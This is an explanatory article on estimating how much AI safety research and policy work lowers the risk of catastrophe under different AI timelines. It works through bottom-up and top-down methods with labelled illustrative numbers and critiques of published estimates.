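# Bottom-up and top-down estimates of how much AI safety work reduces risk in different scenarios

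## What leverage means and why it is estimated scenario by scenario

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The people who do and fund this work have to choose between projects that take very different lengths of time to produce results, and nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, has put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord compares these forecasts in *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. Since about 2021, people have tried to quantify what a given amount of safety work achieves,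 in a small literature published largely on internet forums, so that such projects can be compared.

A researcher has two job offers. In the first, she would adapt existing monitoring techniques to an AI company's current models, and the company would be using the results by the end of 2027. In the second, she would build a new research group from graduate students, which would produce most of its useful work between 2030 and 2035. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, most of the group's work will come too late. If they take it over in 2035, the monitoring tools will probably be obsolete by then, along with the models they were made for.

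Suppose she gives the 2027 date a 20% chance and the 2035 date 80%, and ignores all others. She guesses that the monitoring work would lower the probability of catastrophe by 50 in a million if 2027 is right, and that the research group would lower it by 10 in a million if 2035 is right. (The numbers are invented.) Then:

- monitoring work: 0.20 × 50 = 10 in a million
- research group: 0.80 × 10 = 8 in a million

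The monitoring work comes out ahead, even though the date it depends on is only a quarter as likely as the other date. It would fall behind if she put the chance of 2027 below one in six, so she needs both numbers.

The 50 and the 10 are estimates of leverage, which is the expected good a given amount of work would do if a particular scenario came about. A scenario is a description of how AI development could go. Leverage estimates are scenario-conditional, meaning they don't account for how likely the scenario is. Someone who finds 2027 implausible should lower the 20% but not the 50, because lowering both would count the same doubt twice.

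A fuller calculation adds up a project's effects in every scenario. If the monitoring job also trained people who would still be useful in 2035, and that was worth 2 in a million there, its total would rise from 10 to 11.6. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simpler exercise. Readers write down their credence in human-level AI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, estimate how much each plan would change the risk, and pursue the plan with the highest effect weighted by credence. As written, the exercise counts each plan's effect only for the date it was made for. One reply objected that a person who plans as if certain of the date has no reason to pick work that would help her find out which date is right.

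Ord applies the same reasoning to his own choice of whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have influence, and he gives transformative AI roughly a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so he expects the book to keep 80% of its value. This 20% loss is smaller than the difference he thinks people often find between their best and second-best options. But he adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work done today, in some cases by a larger factor than the risk of being late reduces the value of slow projects.

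### The three scenarios

The most careful treatment of leverage by scenario is Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). In its three scenarios, AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and much else changes with the date.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds the decisive systems. Progress after automation is fast because it comes mainly from better software. The world looks much as it does now, in that governments make little use of AI and there are no binding international agreements. The safety field has money but cannot spend most of it well in the time left.

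By 2035 the leading companies may have lost their lead, perhaps after a slump in AI progress and investment, and China may be ahead, especially if it has learned to make its own advanced chips. Governments and firms will have had a decade to adjust to AI systems at least as capable as today's. Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to lead by 2045. The safety field will have had about twenty more years to learn and gather resources, but it may find few good uses for those resources if the field is crowded or the important decisions are made in China. Progress after automation will probably be slower, which might give safety researchers time to hire large amounts of human-level AI labour.

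Because of these differences, a single figure for a project's value is of little use. Outreach to high-school students does far less good in the 2027 scenario than in the later two, as does support for candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach higher office. Detailed plans built on existing techniques are most valuable if the 2027 scenario is right. Ord notes that, in general, work tailored to today's AI loses value over time. The transformer, the design behind current language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote.

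Planning only for the most likely scenario would not be enough either. Ord splits the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI early, into American presidential terms. The forecast gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

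### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

So far "good" has meant a lower probability of catastrophe. Forethought's definition is wider. It measures the value of the future on a scale where 0 is a future in which AI systems have taken control from humanity and 1 is the best future humanity could achieve, and it separates two ways of raising the expected value:

> takeover impact = change in the probability of avoiding takeover × value of the future without takeover
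>
> trajectory impact = change in the value of the future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

Suppose the probability of avoiding takeover is 0.80 and the value of the future without takeover is 0.40. A research programme that raises the probability to 0.81 has a takeover impact of 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. A programme against AI-assisted coups that raises the value to 0.41 without changing the probability has a trajectory impact of 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. With these made-up inputs, raising the value by 0.01 does twice as much good as raising the probability by 0.01, because each gain is multiplied by the other quantity and the probability is twice the value.

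Some work does both. For that case the newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula in a footnote:

> ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b), given a scenario F

P is the probability of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if takeover is avoided. The subscript b marks the baseline without the work, and x marks the case with it. The trajectory term uses Pₓ, where the simpler definition uses P_b, so that the two terms add up exactly to the whole gain, PₓKₓ − P_bK_b. If one programme had both effects in the example, the formula would give 0.0121 and the simpler definition 0.0120. For one person's work the difference is negligible.

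The second factor in takeover impact, the value of a future without takeover, affects where a safety researcher's work does most good, even though she has no influence on it. Preventing a takeover is worth less in a scenario where the likely alternative is a dictatorship. Forethought guesses that the future without takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Its example is a person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035. At the upper end of that guess, she would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in 2027 to have more leverage in the earlier scenario. Even then, according to the note, a large enough difference in how likely the scenarios are could outweigh the difference in leverage.

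### Units

Many other estimates give only the change in probability, usually in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, equates one microdoom with about 8,000 lives saved among the 8 billion people now alive. A commenter there said the unit lets people compare projects even if they disagree wildly about how many future generations there might be. Another replied that the unit covers total risk, so two people who agree on how much some work lowers the risk over the next few years can still disagree a hundredfold about microdooms if they disagree about how long the dangerous period will last.

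The marginal effect is what the next worker adds, while the average effect is the total effect of all workers divided by their number. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (Taylor, 2022) divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the expected number of researchers, and a commenter objected that this gives the average effect. They argued that a field of 500 would have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000, so people who join late add less than the average. Taylor added a correction to the spreadsheet.

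The microdoom post happens to show how large the gap can be. One of its models has risk falling with the logarithm of the workforce, by 20 percentage points in all once the field reaches 100,000 people, and yields 49 microdooms for one more career. Another model credits a field of 350 people with a reduction of 10 points so far, and yields a mean of 286 microdooms each. The two look like rival estimates. But if the logarithmic curve starts at a single worker and the field stands at 350, it also gives a total of about 10 points so far, and the next person adds just under 50 microdooms. The models then agree about the field, and nearly all of the sixfold difference is the difference between marginal and average. (The post itself calls its models extremely naive.)

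Neither number is an estimate for a typical worker. The second model assumes that 10% of the people do 90% of the good, which puts the median person at 31 microdooms. Taylor replied that newcomers who cannot yet tell where they will fall in that distribution should expect the mean. The marginal effect can also be larger than the average. Another commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a whole organisation might solve a problem that no single researcher could, in which case the people who complete the team add more than the average.

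**Percentage points and fractions of the remaining risk.** A cut of 10 percentage points takes a risk of 20% to 10%, and a risk of 70% to 60%. A cut of a tenth of the risk takes 20% to 18%, and 70% to 63%. When an estimate is given as a fraction, the number of percentage points removed depends on the starting risk. For example, the career calculator in Hazem (2026), *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. It started from a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which the post attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group said its published figure was 25%. A doubling removes 375 microdooms if the starting risk is 0.75%, and 12,500 if it is 25%. Hazem has since endorsed the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. An estimate for a particular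 scenario also has to start from the risk in that scenario. Forethought, for example, thinks takeover risk is higher when automation comes early.

**Workers, worker-years and dollars.** NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, converts the effect of the whole field into a price by way of its headcount, the average length of a career so far and the cost of a person per year. Take values from inside the ranges given there: 1,000 people, five years each, $100,000 a year, and a total risk reduction of 1 percentage point. The field has then spent $500 million. Its effect comes to

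- 10 microdooms per worker,
- 2 microdooms per worker-year,
- $5 million per basis point (a basis point is 0.01%, or 100 microdooms).

All three figures are averages that express the same effectiveness in different units. A reader who compared the first two without converting them would think one author was five times as optimistic as the other. If "per worker" meant a forty-year career at the same pay, 10 microdooms per worker would come to $40 million per basis point instead of $5 million.

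The length of a career depends on the scenario. Hazem assumes that a safety researcher's career ends when human-level AI arrives. If that happens around 2033, a student who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 years to work, or 1.7 researcher-years after discounting for beginners' lower output. Under the same assumption, the student contributes nothing in the 2027 scenario.

Some dollar figures measure what funders would pay to reduce risk, not how much the work reduces it. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* (2021), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what funders should be willing to pay at the margin for one basis point less risk. The person who asked was comfortable with about $100 million. Such an answer sets a maximum price but is little guide to what the work costs. NunoSempere suspects that confusing what something is worth with what it sells for has inflated valuations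 in this area, and compares this to headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner but sell for under $500.

### What is in dispute

There are two competing methods for estimating leverage. A bottom-up estimate starts with one agenda, a line of safety research with its own goal and methods. It multiplies the chance that the agenda produces a method that works, the chance that the developers who matter adopt that method in time, and the chance that adoption prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Dividing the result by the amount of work the agenda needs gives the effect per worker or per year.

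A top-down estimate starts with the amount of risk that the whole field's work removes, or that doubling the field would remove. The estimator then divides that amount to get the reduction from a single unit of work.

Sceptics doubt that figures this speculative should guide anyone's choice of work at all. Some of them draw on a 2011 essay by the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky against taking expected-value estimates literally.

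## The bottom-up view: build the estimate from success, adoption and decisiveness

In a bottom-up estimate, the effect of extra work on an agenda is the product of three factors, one for each step from research to a prevented catastrophe:

> risk reduction = rise in success probability × adoption probability × decisiveness probability

The success probability is the chance that an agenda produces a method that works. The estimate counts only the amount that the extra work adds to this chance. The adoption probability is the chance that the developers who matter use the method in time, given that it works. The decisiveness probability is the chance, given adoption, that the method prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

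Each factor is conditional on one scenario, F. In full:

> ΔR = [P(S | F, extra work) − P(S | F, no extra work)] × P(A | S, F) × P(D | A, S, F)

Here ΔR is the risk reduction, S, A and D stand for success, adoption and decisiveness, and the vertical bar means "given".

### What each step holds fixed

The rise in success is the difference in success between a world with the extra work and one without it. In both worlds, the rest of the field carries on as before, and AI research becomes fully automated on the same date. If another group would have built the same method a year later, and still in time, the extra work adds almost nothing.

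The definition of success has to stay the same at every step of the estimate. Suppose a method for catching dishonest AI models counts as a success once it performs well on today's models. Companies may well adopt it, but it could fail on later, more dangerous systems, so its decisiveness should be low. If success means that the method works on those later systems, success is less likely and decisiveness is higher. Using the easier definition for success and the stricter one for decisiveness makes the final estimate too high.

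Decisiveness already contains the baseline risk, which is the chance of catastrophe without the method. If the baseline risk is 20% and the method would prevent a quarter of those catastrophes, decisiveness is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. Multiplying the final result by the 20% risk again would make it five times too small. Decisiveness also cannot exceed the baseline risk. Hazem cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records on real-world questions, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Anyone who accepts that figure for a scenario and counts only extinction cannot give a method a decisiveness of 5% there.

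The baseline for decisiveness should be the risk in worlds where the earlier steps went well, which may differ from the overall risk. Suppose half of the possible leading developers are careful and carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, while the other half are careless and carry a 30% risk. The overall risk is 20%. But if only careful developers would adopt the method, the baseline is 10%, and the estimate should be half as large as one based on the overall risk.

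Forethought faced the same kind of dependence when it estimated the value of a future without AI takeover. The appendix to its note multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The last is the chance that people reflect well on their values and strike good bargains with others, given that the world has already avoided an extreme concentration of power and other global catastrophes. One of the estimators reasoned that these problems are harder to handle if AI arrives early, so a world that handled them anyway would probably be unusually competent. That raises the last probability more in the early scenario than in the later ones.

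### Ten extra researchers in two scenarios

Suppose ten researchers join an agenda. The table shows estimates of what they add in the short (2027) and medium (2035) scenarios. All the numbers are invented.

| | Short scenario | Medium scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in success probability | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Adoption probability | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Decisiveness probability | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Risk reduction | 0.0005 | 0.00018 |
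| Microdooms, all ten | 500 | 180 |
| Microdooms, each | 50 | 18 |

Forethought gives reasons for the differences between the columns. Success rises more in the medium scenario because researchers have longer to work and can build on better ideas. Adoption is less likely in that scenario. Safety researchers now have close ties to the leading AI companies, and many work for them, but Forethought expects this influence to shrink if governments take over AI projects or the lead passes to China. Decisiveness is lower because there is probably less risk left to remove, and because governments and other institutions have had longer to deal with the problem themselves.

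The estimate for the short scenario is 2.8 times higher, mostly because decisiveness is 2.5 times higher. In the medium scenario, the ten researchers' success is 1.5 times higher but adoption is 1.7 times lower, so these two differences nearly cancel. If decisiveness were 0.05 in both scenarios, each researcher would remove 45 microdooms in the medium scenario, almost as many as in the short one. If only adoption were made equal, at 0.5, the medium figure would rise to just 30.

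These figures assume that the field would otherwise lack these ten people. But a person who accepts a job may only be taking the place of somebody almost as good. Hazem's calculator therefore has a separate factor for replaceability, set at 30%, which would cut 50 microdooms to 15. Hazem calls the 30% a judgement call. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold, which Hazem takes as a sign that newcomers are not fully replaceable. But the faster growth in applications could equally mean that someone else is ready to take the job.

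### Taylor's career model

Taylor's 2022 model of a career in AI safety uses a similar chain. Hazem looked for earlier calculations of what one more safety researcher achieves and found only Taylor's.

Taylor was choosing a career and wanted to know how far opinions about AI would have to shift before safety work stopped looking worthwhile. The model is a table in which each column holds one set of opinions. The inputs include the chance that AI systems will outperform very effective people at most economically useful work, the chance that such systems are misaligned by default (pursue goals their developers did not intend), and the chance that safety researchers avert disaster if they are. The number of researchers and the size of the future at stake are also inputs. Taylor gave such AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 20% within twenty and 50% within fifty. In the columns where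 safety work plausibly matters, the research community has a 10% chance of averting disaster if the systems are misaligned by default.

Taylor concluded that the work looks tremendously valuable unless someone is confident in a combination of claims, roughly that the field will be well staffed, its work is very unlikely to help, and humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway. This result depends heavily on the number of people who might live in the far future. A commenter pointed out that the same number also raises the value of other work to protect the long-term future, such as biosecurity, so it gives no reason to choose AI safety over those careers. Taylor agreed, and said the comparison had been with an ordinary academic career.

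The model is also weak as an estimate of leverage, because it treats the danger in some detail but uses a single figure, 10%, to cover whether the research works, whether developers use it and whether that is enough. Two people could agree on 10% even if one expects the research to fail and the other expects companies to ignore it. They would disagree about what to do next, since only the second has much reason to try to persuade companies.

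The model also gives an average effect, as a commenter objected, and an example shows how far this can be from the marginal one. Suppose the chance of misalignment by default is 20% and the field has 1,000 people (both figures are made up). Then the chain gives

> 0.20 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000 = 20 microdooms each.

The next person to join adds 20 microdooms only if every researcher adds the same amount. Taylor's correction instead assumes that contributions shrink exponentially as the field grows, and calculates the rate of decline from how much of its effect the field would keep at half its size. If it would keep half, contributions aren't shrinking and the next person adds 20 microdooms. If it would keep 70%, the next person adds about 38% of the average, or 7.6 microdooms. If it would keep 90%, the next person adds about 1.1.

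So the correction depends heavily on a question that nobody has data to answer. The commenter who raised the objection instead suggested assuming a fixed reduction for each doubling of effort, which is the usual top-down approach. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down the relation between talent and results.

The three-factor formula avoids the averaging error as long as its first factor is the increase in the chance of success due to the added work. Suppose forty researchers have a 16% chance of success in the short scenario, and ten more would raise it to 18%. Dividing the 18% among all fifty gives 0.36 percentage points each, but the ten newcomers add only 0.2 points each. An estimator who doesn't know how much the chance would rise, and uses a share of the total instead, makes the same averaging error.

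### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, built a software model for weighing up projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users supply the parameters. Because many of these are uncertain or controversial, the model uses a Monte Carlo method, which draws values at random many times to produce a spread of possible effects.

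For a project on AI misalignment, the chain starts with the chance that the project has any effect at all, then asks whether the effect is good or bad, and then how large it is. According to a commenter on Hazem's post, the default settings for a small project give a 96.4% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. A bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. If a good effect lowers the risk by r, the expected reduction is

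> 0.036 × (0.70 × r − 0.30 × 0.30 × r) = 0.022r.

The value would be 0.025r if there were no chance of harm, so the possibility of harm reduces it by about an eighth. With the other settings unchanged, the project would do more harm than good on average only if a bad effect were more than 2.3 times as large as a good one.

The 3.6% chance of an effect combines success, adoption and decisiveness, much as Taylor's 10% does. The model also includes an explicit chance of doing harm, which the basic three-factor formula lacks. Rethink Priorities has since built another model, which rates charitable funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support. That deals with the averaging problem in principle, although someone still has to estimate the marginal effects.

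### Why split the estimate at all

The best argument for the bottom-up method is that it can show two people exactly where they disagree. Forethought's appendix is a good example, although it estimates the value of the future and not the effect of research. Two estimators, whom the appendix calls Mia and Will, each filled in the same chain. For the 2027 scenario they gave these probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on the rows above:

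| | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 98.5% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 16.0% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 34.5% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.044 |

Their results differ almost fivefold, mostly because of the third row. Will is slightly more optimistic than Mia about both coups and wars, which readers could not have told from the products alone. But he gives some weight to the view that few starting values are good enough to lead to a near-best future, perhaps only those of people already sympathetic to a broadly utilitarian outlook. This disagreement is about ethics, so better forecasts of AI progress would do little to settle it.

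The estimators had expected the future to be worth more if AI arrived late, but they changed their minds during the exercise because they had underrated how much more likely China would be to dominate by then. They cautioned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have led them to rank the 2027 scenario highest.

A second advantage is that different people can supply different factors. Researchers on an agenda can judge whether ten more people would help, people who have worked inside AI companies can judge what those companies would adopt, and forecasters can estimate the baseline risk. Other factors can come from data. Hazem's figure for how much a beginner produces, for instance, comes from a study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of researchers accounted for about 15% of the output, or 0.30 of the average per person. Listing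 the factors separately lets a reader see that this figure has evidence behind it and the 30% for replaceability does not, although research output in Norway in the 1980s is a rough guide to AI safety.

The chain also makes it possible to calculate what would change the answer. In the example of the ten researchers, the medium scenario would catch up with the short one if any one of these were true of it:

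- the rise in success probability was 0.083 instead of 0.03
- the adoption probability was 0.83 instead of 0.3
- the decisiveness probability was 0.056 instead of 0.02.

An adoption probability of 0.83 is hard to believe for work that may end up in the hands of a foreign government. A decisiveness of 0.056 is easier to imagine if the risk in 2035 turns out higher than expected. An estimator with a week to spare would therefore do better to study the risk in 2035 than to study adoption.

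We can use the same chain to compare research with other kinds of work. Suppose the agenda has an 18% chance of success in the short scenario, and a small team could raise the probability of adoption from 0.50 to 0.55 by getting companies ready to use the method. The team would reduce risk by 0.18 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 450 microdooms, nearly as much as the ten researchers would.

Psychologists have studied whether splitting a judgement into steps makes it more accurate. A chain of estimates can help two people understand their disagreement even if its product is no better than a direct guess. But an estimator who makes the same kind of mistake at every step will compound the error.

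### Agendas that overlap

Adding up the estimates for separate agendas overstates their combined effect when the agendas would prevent the same catastrophes. In the short scenario, thirty agendas might each have an 18% chance of success, a 0.5 chance of adoption and a decisiveness of 0.05. Each would lower the risk by 0.45 percentage points on its own, which adds up to 13.5 points. But if all thirty methods would prevent the same catastrophes, and those make up 5 points of risk, together they can't remove more than 5 points. If their chances of success and adoption are independent, they remove about 4.7 points.

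The usual remedy is to estimate each agenda assuming all the others continue. The definition of decisiveness already requires this, since "without the method" means a world that still has every other method. For a single decision, the correction is often small. Suppose ten researchers would remove 500 microdooms if theirs were the only agenda, but a rival agenda would prevent the same catastrophes if it worked and was adopted. If the rival has a 9% chance of doing both, the ten researchers still remove 455 microdooms, but if it has an 80% chance, they remove only 100.

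The overlap is greater if the two agendas tend to succeed together. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, and both methods work only if it is easy. The rival is then more likely to have worked in the cases where the ten researchers succeed. If easy and hard are equally likely, the rival has an 18% chance of working in the easy case, and the ten researchers remove 410 microdooms.

Two agendas can also depend on each other. A test that detects dishonest models and a method for retraining them may each be useless without the other. Each then looks decisive if its estimate assumes the other goes ahead. Adding those two estimates would count the same benefit twice, so a funder deciding whether to pay for both should estimate them as one project.

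All this weakens the argument that specialists can each supply their own factor. A specialist in one agenda has to judge how likely the other agendas are to succeed before she can say what hers would add.

### Benefits outside the chain

Researchers gain skills even when their agenda fails, but the formula counts a failed agenda as achieving nothing. Forethought notes that a research community built to prepare for AI arriving early could turn to other problems if it arrives later. The estimate for the later scenario should include that benefit.

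A failure can also be evidence that alignment is hard, which might persuade companies or governments to slow down. An estimator can multiply the probabilities for this route separately. Suppose the ten researchers have a 1% chance of producing convincing evidence, decision-makers have a 20% chance of acting on it, and their action has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. This adds 100 microdooms to the 500 from the main route. For an agenda whose main purpose is to find out how dangerous AI systems are, this route could easily be the larger one.

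Nobody can list every route, so some estimators add a margin for the ones they miss. Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit all the premises, and called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". A commenter thought even the higher figure reflected far too much confidence that things would go well. The margin avoids counting the missing routes as zero, but its size is a direct guess, which multiplying the probabilities of separate premises was meant to replace.

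### Harmful side effects

Safety work can also raise the risk. One commenter on Hazem's post believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Commenters on Taylor's model suggested that the field might also give decision-makers a false sense of safety or draw people into work on more capable AI, and that researchers eager for recognition might publish dangerous ideas.

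Many of these harms can happen even if the method fails. In the example, the ten researchers' benefit depends on three steps, each with a probability of one half or less, while a harm may depend on only one. If there is a 5% chance that their work makes AI products more attractive and thereby raises the risk by 1 percentage point, the expected harm is 500 microdooms, which cancels the whole benefit. Ten people would rarely have such a large effect on the industry, but an effect a tenth as large would still cancel 50 microdooms of the benefit.

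The obvious fix is to subtract a term for harm, as Rethink Priorities' model does. Hazem suggested something similar in reply to the commenter. For example, each doubling of safety staff might have a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, which is still an 8% reduction on average. The commenter wasn't sure this was the right approach, and thought that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past work did harm and a plan to avoid repeating it. Such a theory would also improve the estimate, because the chance of harm differs greatly between projects. A technique that makes AI models more useful to customers may speed up the industry even if it does nothing for safety, while a study of whether a model is lying is much less likely to speed it up.

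## The top-down view: guess the risk removed by each doubling of the field

A top-down estimator asks how much less likely a catastrophe would be if the whole field, rather than any separate agenda, did twice as much work. Her answer, in percentage points, is the risk reduction per doubling, or k. To estimate the effect of one more person from k, she also needs the size of the field, E.

Here is one way to arrive at k. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes a fixed amount of research, but nobody knows whether that amount is 100 researcher-years, 100 million or something in between. The upper figure is a million times the lower one, which is about 20 doublings. If the true amount is equally likely to fall in any of them, each doubling of the work adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Suppose too that success averts a catastrophe in a fifth of worlds. In the rest, developers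 ignore the solution or there would have been no catastrophe anyway. Then

> k = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point per doubling.

The fifth replaces the adoption and decisiveness probabilities of a bottom-up estimate, and like them it must be judged separately for each scenario.

### Why doublings are the unit

The reasoning goes back to Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and to essays he wrote for the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He considered problems whose difficulty people don't know even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. In his simplified picture, a problem is solved completely once the total work reaches some threshold, and any less work achieves nothing. Because nobody knows where the threshold lies, the chance of success rises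 smoothly as the work adds up.

Cotton-Barratt offers a rough test for this kind of ignorance: no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold. In the example above, each tenfold range has a chance of one in six. Probability spread so widely can't be far from flat on a logarithmic scale, so he treats it as exactly flat. If x is the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and y is the most, then

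> chance of success within z units of work = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, although the second step takes ten thousand times as much work.

The estimator also has to allow for the work already done without solving the problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong post, puts AI safety work so far at very roughly 10,000 researcher-years. If that wasn't enough, the threshold lies between 10,000 and 100 million researcher-years, a range of only 13.3 doublings. Each doubling then adds 7.5 points to the chance of success, and k rises from 1 point to 1.5.

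The flat distribution is used for convenience, but other ways of expressing ignorance give similar results. For example, under a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds is α/z, where z is the work already done and α reflects how hard such problems tend to be. As with the flat distribution, this chance is inversely proportional to the work already done.

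Both distributions assume that the problem has a solution, but Cotton-Barratt points out that some problems are impossible. An estimator who sees a 25% chance that this one is impossible should cut k by a quarter. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation fails when people know more about the difficulty than it assumes. For example, if safety will need 50,000 researcher-years of routine testing on top of any discoveries, the next two doublings, from 10,000 to 40,000, can't bring success, and later ones are worth more.

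### Fields with many problems

AI safety may well consist of many problems. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that the same pattern should hold for a whole field. Suppose a field has ten problems of difficulty 100, ten of difficulty 1,000, and so on, and that solving a hard problem is on average no more useful than solving an easy one. Researchers who start with the easy problems need 1,000 units of work for the first batch and 10,000 for the second. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before and does about as much good, so benefits rise with the logarithm of the work.

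This doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the work from 1,000 units to 2,000 divided the marginal return by 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, the same doubling divided it by 1.9.

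Some evidence for a logarithmic curve comes from other fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had come at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which fits a logarithmic curve. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that this may have other causes. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew logarithmically with the total number of contributors only in mature scientific fields. In young fields, it grew with the square root of the total.

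AI safety is a young field, which could greatly change the estimated value of the next worker. On a square-root curve, the next worker always adds half as much as the average worker so far. On a logarithmic curve that starts with a single worker, the next worker in a field of 1,100 adds only a seventh as much as the average. Two people who agreed on what the field had achieved so far, but used different curves, would differ by a factor of 3.5 on the next worker's contribution. But as Cotton-Barratt himself says, it isn't clear that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress.

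The commenter who objected to the averaging in Taylor's career model applied this approach to AI safety. They proposed spreading one's credence that alignment research makes the difference over a number of doublings of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort. They thought that if the next doubling removed 5–10% of the remaining risk, the results would be only a bit smaller than Taylor's. With a starting risk of 20%, that doubling would reduce risk by 1 to 2 percentage points.

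### The effect of one more worker

If each doubling removes k, the total reduction is k × log₂E plus a constant. The slope of that curve is the marginal effect:

> effect of the next worker = k ÷ (E × ln 2)

Doubling a field of E workers takes E new workers. Together they remove an amount of risk k, which averages k/E each. The first new worker removes 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times that average, because returns diminish as more workers join.

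For E, the usual source is McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. With k at 1 percentage point and E at 1,100, the next worker removes

> 0.01 ÷ (1,100 × 0.693) = 13 microdooms.

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. Commenters found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical safety workers, not 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. The larger problem is probably that the count misses researchers outside AI safety organisations, including many in universities and in China. If the true number is 2,200, the next worker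 removes 6.6 microdooms instead of 13.

The formula also works with accumulated researcher-years instead of headcount, but the answers can be very different because doubling today's headcount does not double the work done since the field began. The table assumes that the field has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years, that headcount otherwise stays at 1,100, and that k is 1 point per doubling of accumulated work. The columns show how much time is left before further work comes too late.

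| | One year left | Nine years left |
|---|---|---|
| Final total with 1,100 workers | 11,100 | 19,900 |
| Final total with 2,200 workers | 12,200 | 29,800 |
| Doublings gained by doubling headcount | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Effect of one more worker, in microdooms | 1.3 | 6.5 |

So 13 microdooms is the upper limit, and one more worker comes close to it only if nearly all the work that will ever matter is still to be done. But if most of the 10,000 researcher-years went into AI models that developers have since replaced, current headcount is the better measure of the field's size, which is a reason to lean towards the higher figure.

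### Straight lines and curves

The post on microdooms also has a linear model, in which growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points of risk and every newcomer removes the same amount. That gives about 10 microdooms per career.

A logarithmic curve through the same two endpoints gives a very different answer for the next person. Going from 350 to 10,000 takes 4.84 doublings, so k is 10 ÷ 4.84 = 2.07 points. The next person then removes

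> 0.0207 ÷ (350 × 0.693) = 85 microdooms.

Once the field has about 2,900 people, a newcomer reduces risk less on the curve than on the straight line, and the ten-thousandth person reduces it by only 3 microdooms. For someone choosing a career now, the curve's estimate is eight times higher than the straight line's, even though both models give the same total for 10,000 people.

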